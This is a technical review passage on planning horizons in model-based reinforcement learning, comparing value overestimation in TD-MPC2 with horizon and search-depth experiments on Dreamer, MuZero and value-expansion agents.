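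Lin and colleagues leave reward errors out of their analysis because, they say, knowledge of the reward function can be guaranteed in most training cases. But TD-MPC2 plans with a learned reward predictor, which takes the same internal state as input as its value networks do. A distorted state could therefore cause errors in both the predicted rewards and the value estimates, and neither bound describes how those errors would combine.

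### Choosing the highest score favours overestimates

Even if errors average zero over all plans, the plan an agent chooses tends to score too high. Suppose 512 plans are each worth exactly 50, and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. A plan picked at random has an expected score of 50. The highest of ten scores averages about 53, and the highest of all 512 averages about 56, so an agent that picks the highest-scoring plan overestimates its value by about 6 on average.

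This does no harm if all the plans are equally good. But if another plan is worth 54 and is scored accurately, the agent will usually choose a plan worth 50 instead. A larger search makes this mistake more likely, because it gives the agent more chances to find a large overestimate.

Real plans share many states and actions, so their errors are correlated, and searching 512 of them probably has a smaller effect than searching 512 plans with independent errors. But TD-MPC2's planner draws new samples in each round around the highest-scoring sequences, so it can move step by step towards a region where the value estimate is too high. Fitting the final distribution to 64 sequences limits the influence of a single score that is too high by chance, but gives little protection if the whole region is overvalued.

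An agent that gathers its own experience can correct some of these errors, but an agent with a fixed dataset can't. For fixed datasets, Sikchi and colleagues run each plan through several learned models and subtract a penalty proportional to the spread of the scores. The penalty makes the agent avoid plans on which the models disagree but, like Dream-MPC's penalty, it doesn't correct for errors that all the networks share.

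### Overestimated values in TD-MPC2

Lin and colleagues found that TD-MPC2 can overestimate values by a large margin even though it keeps gathering new experience. They compared its value estimates at the start of an episode with the average discounted return from 100 episodes. The policy network chose the actions in those episodes without the planner, because TD-MPC2 trains its value estimates to predict the return from that network's actions.

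| Task | Number of controls | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, slide task | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

An overestimate of 2,159% means the estimate was more than 22 times the true value. This may be partly because the true value was low, since a modest absolute error is a large percentage of a small return. The percentages also don't show how much the errors varied between plans, and that variation is what affects the planner's choices.

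Lin and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between the planner, which chooses the agent's real actions, and the policy network, which chooses the next action in each value target. If the value estimate is too high for an action that only the policy network would choose, the agent may never try that action. The inflated estimate still enters the targets for earlier states and raises their value estimates too.

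Good planning can preserve a value error by keeping the agent away from the evidence that would correct it. In one example, a small network has six states, two of which end the episode, and the agent overvalues the worse ending. When it starts on the left, one step of lookahead is enough for it to reach the better ending and collect 10 points, so it doesn't correct its estimate of the other ending. When it later starts on the right, that error leads it to the worse ending. An agent without lookahead would have gone to the overvalued ending first and corrected the estimate.

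Lin and colleagues' theory supports this account less strongly than their measurements do. They prove an upper limit on the difference between the planner's return and the policy network's, which depends on the difference in the previous round of training multiplied by (1 + γ^H) / (1 − γ^H). At γ = 0.99 and H = 3, this factor is about 66, so the limit soon exceeds the largest possible return. They acknowledge that the limit is loose. It allows the difference to grow but can't show that it does.

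They also prove that if the two policies have very different returns, they must choose actions differently. With rewards of at most 1, a difference in return of 50 guarantees only that the total variation distance between the policies' action probabilities is at least 0.0025 in some state. This lower bound is too small to explain the errors in the table.

### Keeping the policy network close to the planner

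The remedy changes how the agent trains its policy network. The network learns to maximise

Q̂(s, a) − α log π(a|s) + β log μ(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy network gives to action a, and μ(a|s) is the probability that the planner gave it when the agent collected the data. The middle term encourages the network to vary its actions. The last term penalises actions that the planner was unlikely to take, so the value targets contain fewer actions that the agent has never tried. Lin and colleagues set β to 1 and leave the last term out early in training, until the agent's value estimates have passed a small threshold. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code.

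Sikchi and colleagues had noticed the same mismatch in LOOP, but they changed the planner instead, keeping its plans close to the policy network's actions. Without this constraint, LOOP learned poorly on a simulated walking task. Lin and colleagues argue that constraining the planner limits exploration. They cite LOOP's worse performance than the original TD-MPC, which had no such constraint, but the two agents also differ in other ways.

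The new training rule greatly reduced the overestimates in all four tasks. Across the humanoid locomotion tasks in HumanoidBench, the agent's average return was more than double TD-MPC2's. The average improvement on seven DeepMind Control Suite tasks was slight, with clear gains for the simulated dog and little change for the humanoid.

More accurate values are a plausible cause of these gains, but the experiments don't isolate their effect. A better policy network could also improve the search directly, because it supplies some of the planner's action sequences and chooses the action at which the agent evaluates the last state. In two tasks, a version whose policy network was trained only to imitate the planner performed about as well as the full method. This supports the idea that staying close to tested actions matters, and suggests that the network gained little from maximising its own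 value estimates. Lin and colleagues also tried another way of keeping the policy network close to the data, which could also reduce overestimation but sometimes made training unstable and performed less well.

Their results show another limitation of the bounds, which keep ε_v fixed while H changes. In the humanoid running task, TD-MPC2's value error grew almost steadily over two million steps with H = 1. With H = 3, it grew faster at first but then slowed, and the agent eventually earned more reward. The horizon affects which actions the agent tries, and therefore how accurate the value estimate becomes.

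## What experiments show about longer and shorter horizons

Experiments that train or test the same agent with different horizons measure effects that the error bounds leave out. Most of the controlled experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and use older agents, such as the first Dreamer and the original MuZero.

### Dreamer with and without a value estimate

In 2019, Hafner and colleagues compared three agents that learned the same kind of world model from images of simulated robots. Dreamer trained its policy network on λ-returns, which include value estimates. The second trained its policy network on only the sum of predicted rewards up to the horizon. The third was PlaNet, which has no policy network and plans with predicted rewards alone.

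Dreamer's final performance depended less on the horizon than the other two agents' did, and it did well even with short horizons. At H = 20, it beat both alternatives on 16 of 20 tasks and tied on the other four. Each action lasted two simulator steps, so 20 imagined steps covered only 40 of the 1,000 simulator steps in an episode. The agents without a value estimate succeeded mainly on tasks like walking, where rewards soon follow the actions that earn them. They struggled with tasks like Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a double pendulum and the reward depends on much earlier actions.

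Across the 20 tasks, Dreamer reached an average score of 823 after 5 million steps, while PlaNet reached 332. We can't attribute the gap to the value estimate alone, because Dreamer also replaced PlaNet's search with a policy network. The second agent is a better control because it also used a policy network, but it still differed from Dreamer in more than one way. It summed rewards without discounting them and used a single horizon instead of a weighted average over several.

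### Where MuZero benefits from search

MuZero uses search to compute training targets, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions after training. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched each of these uses on and off separately in eight tasks. The tasks included Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pacman with randomly generated mazes, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

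The simplest version of the agent looked one step ahead to compute training targets and chose every action with its policy network. The versions in the table added search of unlimited depth to compute targets, to choose actions during training, or both, but none of them searched at test time. A score of 0 matches an untrained agent, and 100 matches full MuZero.

| Task | Deep search for targets | Deep search for collecting data | Both |
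|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah running | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid standing | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Go (9 × 9 board) | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

The simplest version had a median of 46.7, so most of the benefit of search came during training. Acrobot and Go were exceptions. In Go, the agent won 72% of its games against a strong amateur program with search at test time and 40% without it.

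Using search to collect data and using it to compute training targets also helped in different tasks. In Sokoban, an agent that searched deeply only to collect data scored no better than an untrained one. In Acrobot, deep search for targets achieved nothing by itself, but it earned some reward when Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to predict observations. This suggests that the original model was too poor to make the deeper targets useful.

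### How deep the search needs to be

Hamrick and colleagues limited the depth of the search during training to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or left it unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations the same. When a simulation reached the limit, the agent used the value estimate at that point, so the limit set the longest horizon in the tree. They tested the resulting policy networks without search.

Search depth made little difference in most tasks. Even in Sokoban and Go, two steps were enough for reasonable performance. The rank correlation between depth and score was 0.96 in Go and between 0.52 and 0.59 in Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, where 1 would mean that deeper search always did better. In Minipacman it was −0.88, so deeper search consistently did worse. Depth had no clear effect in the other three tasks. These correlations measure how consistently the score changed with depth, so a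 high correlation can occur even when the improvement is small.

Two steps may be enough because the value estimate covers everything after them. The agents used γ = 0.995 in Atari and the control tasks, so the value estimate would make up 99% of a two-step score if rewards were constant. MuZero also searches repeatedly during training, so its networks can accumulate many small improvements that no single shallow search would find.

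The number of simulations during training mattered more. Performance generally rose with more simulations in all eight tasks, although too many reduced it in many of them. In Ms. Pacman, two simulations per move were enough for the agent to learn well. More simulations let the search compare more actions as well as look further ahead, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon.

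### More search after training

Hamrick and colleagues also gave fully trained agents up to 625 simulations per move in every task except Go. Search with the usual number of simulations improved performance by 7.4 percentage points over the policy network alone, but increasing the number to 625 lowered the median score by 4.7 points. With more simulations, performance improved slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban but got worse in Minipacman.

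Errors in the learned model could explain the decline, so the researchers replaced the model with the real simulator. Extra simulations then helped in most tasks, but the median gain was only about 2 points. Performance in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, partly because the simulator contained information that the agent couldn't observe, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

The value estimate can do great harm even when the model is correct, as tests with a different search method show. *Breadth-first search* expands every action at one depth before going deeper, without guidance from the policy network. The agent also took the highest score in each branch instead of the average. Performance collapsed with both the simulator and the learned model.

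Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to compare all of them one step ahead. When the agent scored the actions using the simulator, the value estimate was the only learned part of each score, yet the agent did much worse than when it followed its policy network. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the value estimates were least accurate after actions the agent rarely took. Choosing the action with the highest score then favours whichever rare action the agent overvalues most.

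The agents also had trouble when both their value estimates and their policy had to generalize to new mazes. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on others. With the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then fell sharply. Search helped more with the simulator, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but their scores levelled off well below those of agents trained on the full range of mazes. At 3,125 simulations, scores were falling even with the simulator.

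### Replacing the learned model with a perfect one

In *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023) gave agents the real simulator as their model to test many researchers' assumption that imagined trajectories must be short because the model's errors compound.

The researchers started with Soft Actor-Critic, a model-free agent whose policy network chooses actions partly at random. In the main experiment, each value target combined one real reward, the rewards from H imagined steps and a discounted value estimate, with H ranging from 0 to 30. The agent still chose its actions with the policy network, so the imagined steps affected its behavior only through training. For every horizon, the researchers compared imagining steps with the simulator and with a learned model. They used five control tasks, from balancing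 a pendulum to making a two-legged cheetah run, with nine runs each.

The first few steps usually helped, but nearly all versions reached their best performance by H = 5. Longer trajectories did not improve performance further and sometimes worsened it. This happened with both the simulator and the learned model, and agents learned at similar speeds with either one in most tasks.

*Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, combined the results across tasks. Imagined steps raised final performance over the model-free agent by at most about 20% with the simulator and made no significant difference with the learned model. In further tests of DQN with a simulator on four miniature Atari games, using up to ten imagined steps gave no benefit.

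Removing compounding error did not make a 30-step horizon much better than a 5-step one, so something else must limit the benefit of long horizons. This doesn't show that model errors are harmless, because the learned models in these tasks were already fairly accurate. Palenicek and colleagues acknowledge that a poor model would hurt learning.

### Looking for another cause

The simplest explanation is that the value estimate was already accurate enough that a longer horizon had little to correct. If the model is exact and the imagined actions come from the agent's own policy, an accurate value estimate gives the same expected target at every horizon, as the first section showed. Palenicek and colleagues examined 25 stages of training in a run of the model-free agent and found that the average target was almost the same for short and long imagined trajectories.

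This supports the explanation, but the average covers many states, so overestimates in some could have cancelled underestimates in others. The same test compared the distribution of targets in each state with the distribution of real returns, and targets from longer trajectories matched that distribution more closely. The extra steps therefore added some information, even though they improved behaviour only a little.

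Longer trajectories also raised the variance of the targets by orders of magnitude, because the policy sampled its actions at random. To test whether this noise cancelled the benefit of longer horizons, Palenicek and colleagues repeated the experiment with DDPG, whose deterministic policy added no randomness with each extra simulated step. They also averaged 30 imagined trajectories for each of Soft Actor-Critic's value targets. Neither change made long horizons more useful, nor did changing γ in the pendulum task.

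In another version, the agent used the imagined trajectories to train its policy network by gradient ascent instead of improving its value targets. Long horizons often prevented it from learning because the gradients became extremely large when calculated back through many steps. In the cheetah task, this problem began at H = 3 with the simulator but only at H = 20 with the learned model. A more accurate model can therefore be worse for this kind of training, perhaps because a neural network smooths out the abrupt changes when a foot hits the ground.

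Palenicek and colleagues also compared the imagined trajectories with Retrace, a method that builds multi-step value targets from stored experience. Retrace gives less weight to later steps if the current policy is less likely to choose the stored actions than the policy that collected them. For example, if an action has become half as likely, the steps after it get half the weight. In these tasks, Retrace performed about as well with real rewards as the learned model did with predicted ones, and it ran up to 15 times faster at H = 5.

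These experiments don't test planning at decision time. Their imagined trajectories followed the current policy, while a planner can choose different actions at every step. Planning over a longer horizon could therefore improve on the current policy even if the value estimate for that policy were exact.

### What MuZero's model can predict

Finding a better plan requires accurate predictions about actions that the agent doesn't normally take. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested these predictions in Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and the Atari game Breakout. For each action sequence, it compared the discounted sum of rewards in the real environment with the sum predicted using the learned model. Neither sum included a value estimate, so any difference came from the learned model and the reward predictor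 together.

When MuZero chose the actions, the error was close to zero over short horizons and grew with each additional step. It grew even though no sequence was longer than those used in training, which had ten steps in the first two tasks and five in Breakout.

He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other tasks. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. They also used models saved early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later, and these models made large errors in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. A deeper search with such a model may never find a better policy, because the model doesn't predict the rewards that make that policy better.

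### Searching with and without the policy network

To see how this affected decisions, He and colleagues removed the value network from MuZero's search. At each leaf, the search took random actions in the model and added up the rewards, with a limit of 16 to 128 steps depending on the task. They compared the learned model with the real environment, and compared searches guided by the policy network with searches that gave every action the same prior.

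Without guidance from the policy network, search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With guidance, it beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than search with the real environment did. In Breakout, it never beat the policy network.

The policy network seems to steer the search away from the model's errors as well as towards good actions. In Cart Pole, prediction errors along the paths that the search explored were smaller when the policy network guided it. This is because the policy network favours familiar actions, for which the model has more training data. The same preference makes it harder for the search to find an unfamiliar action that would be better.

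Removing the value network tested the model severely, because the random continuations could extend far beyond the five or ten steps used in training. Ordinary MuZero can stop at a leaf and use its value estimate, so the experiment shows what the model and reward predictor can do without that estimate and doesn't measure how well MuZero normally plans.

### Decoding MuZero's imagined states

In *Interpreting the Learned Model in MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns MuZero's internal states into pictures. This let them compare an imagined state with the real observation after the same actions. They used 9 × 9 Go, a version of Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong.

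In Go, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a small number of steps and became blurry by about 20. In Breakout, mistakes in the score, paddle and bricks accumulated sooner. The researchers also used the model to generate whole games from the first move and reduced the resulting pictures to two dimensions. The path through these pictures still followed the real game in Go, but in Breakout it did so only when the model restarted from a real observation five steps earlier, matching the five-step sequences used in training.

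Some of the difference comes from the decoder, which sometimes left out the ball in Breakout even without any imagined steps but reproduced familiar Go positions accurately. Blurrier pictures after 20 steps therefore don't prove that the Atari model predicts rewards or values worse.

The researchers also measured values directly. In Gomoku, the errors in individual value estimates grew as the model imagined further ahead, then levelled off. Averages over 15 or 30 estimates had much smaller errors, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. MuZero's search averages leaf values in a similar way, which helps explain how it can play well with an inaccurate model. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues), a retitled version of the study, reports a similar benefit in Go. In Pong, the errors were small with or without averaging.

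MuZero can continue searching after a Gomoku game has ended, reaching positions that are impossible in the real game, and larger searches do so more often. The decoded boards for these positions were blurry, but the value estimates still indicated the right winner for about ten steps past the end before becoming much less accurate.

Finally, Guei and colleagues varied the number of simulations per move. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the agent was already close to a perfect score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the number reached the thousands. The researchers attribute the drop to accumulated value errors, although they didn't repeat the test with a perfect model. All the agents had trained with fewer than 20 simulations per move, so these searches were much larger than the ones that produced their training data.

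### Results since 2025

More recent comparisons also show gains from moderate lookahead, but several change other things besides the horizon. In Huang and colleagues' 2025 tests on Atari, options of up to three actions improved MuZero's average scores more than options of up to six, although the longer options produced deeper searches. The longer options were also harder to predict, so depth may not explain the difference.

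In 2025, Lin and colleagues varied the horizon of TD-MPC2 and found that H = 3 eventually beat H = 1 on a humanoid running task. The two agents collected different experience, so the result includes the horizon's effect on training.

Spieler and Behnke (2026) tested planning with trained TD-MPC2 networks that they kept fixed. Planning three steps ahead worked better than taking actions directly from the policy network. On the DeepMind Control Suite and HumanoidBench, the gains were much larger with TD-MPC2's sampling planner than with Dream-MPC, even though both used the same horizon.

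Gupta and Lee (2026) found that DreamerV3 learned faster with an adjustable cutoff than with a fixed one, which suggests that the best horizon may vary between situations within the same task.

### Which results are comparable

These studies use "horizon" to mean different things, and a step can cover a different amount of time in each. One imagined step covered two simulator steps in the first Dreamer and four video frames in Hamrick and colleagues' Atari experiments. Search depth also need not grow in proportion to the number of simulations. In Gomoku, Guei and colleagues found that increasing simulations from 400 to more than 10,000 only doubled the average search depth, from about 15 to 30.

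| Study | What the researchers varied | How the agent chose actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Hamrick and colleagues, depth experiment | Search depth during training | Policy network |
| Palenicek and colleagues | Imagined steps in training | Policy network |
| Hamrick and colleagues, test-time experiment | Simulations per move and type of model | Search with value estimates |
| Guei and colleagues | Simulations per move | Search with value estimates |
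| He and colleagues | Simulations, type of model and guidance | Search without value estimates |
| Lin and colleagues | Steps in each plan | Planner with value estimates |

Hamrick and colleagues' depth experiment and the work of Palenicek and colleagues both varied lookahead during training and then tested a policy network. Both found that most of the benefit came from the first few steps, although they used different agents and mostly different tasks. This agreement doesn't show that the benefit had the same cause. Hamrick and colleagues' agent, MuZero, used search to find better actions, and the search also changed the agent's experience, while Palenicek and colleagues' main experiment changed only the value targets.

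The two experiments on simulations per move are the most directly comparable, since both tested trained MuZero agents with larger searches and included Ms. Pacman. In that game, Hamrick and colleagues found no clear change in performance up to 625 simulations with the learned model, and Guei and colleagues found a decline only in the thousands, so the results are compatible. They provide little evidence about TD-MPC2, which searches differently.

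Replacing MuZero's learned model with a real simulator helped only slightly in most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks, but it helped a great deal when He and colleagues did it in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The two studies used different tasks and also searched differently. Hamrick and colleagues kept the value network, which could make up for a weak model by estimating the value of states after only a few steps. He and colleagues removed it, so the search had to rely on the rewards it found in the model. How much an agent gains from a better model thus depends on how well its value estimate already guides its decisions.
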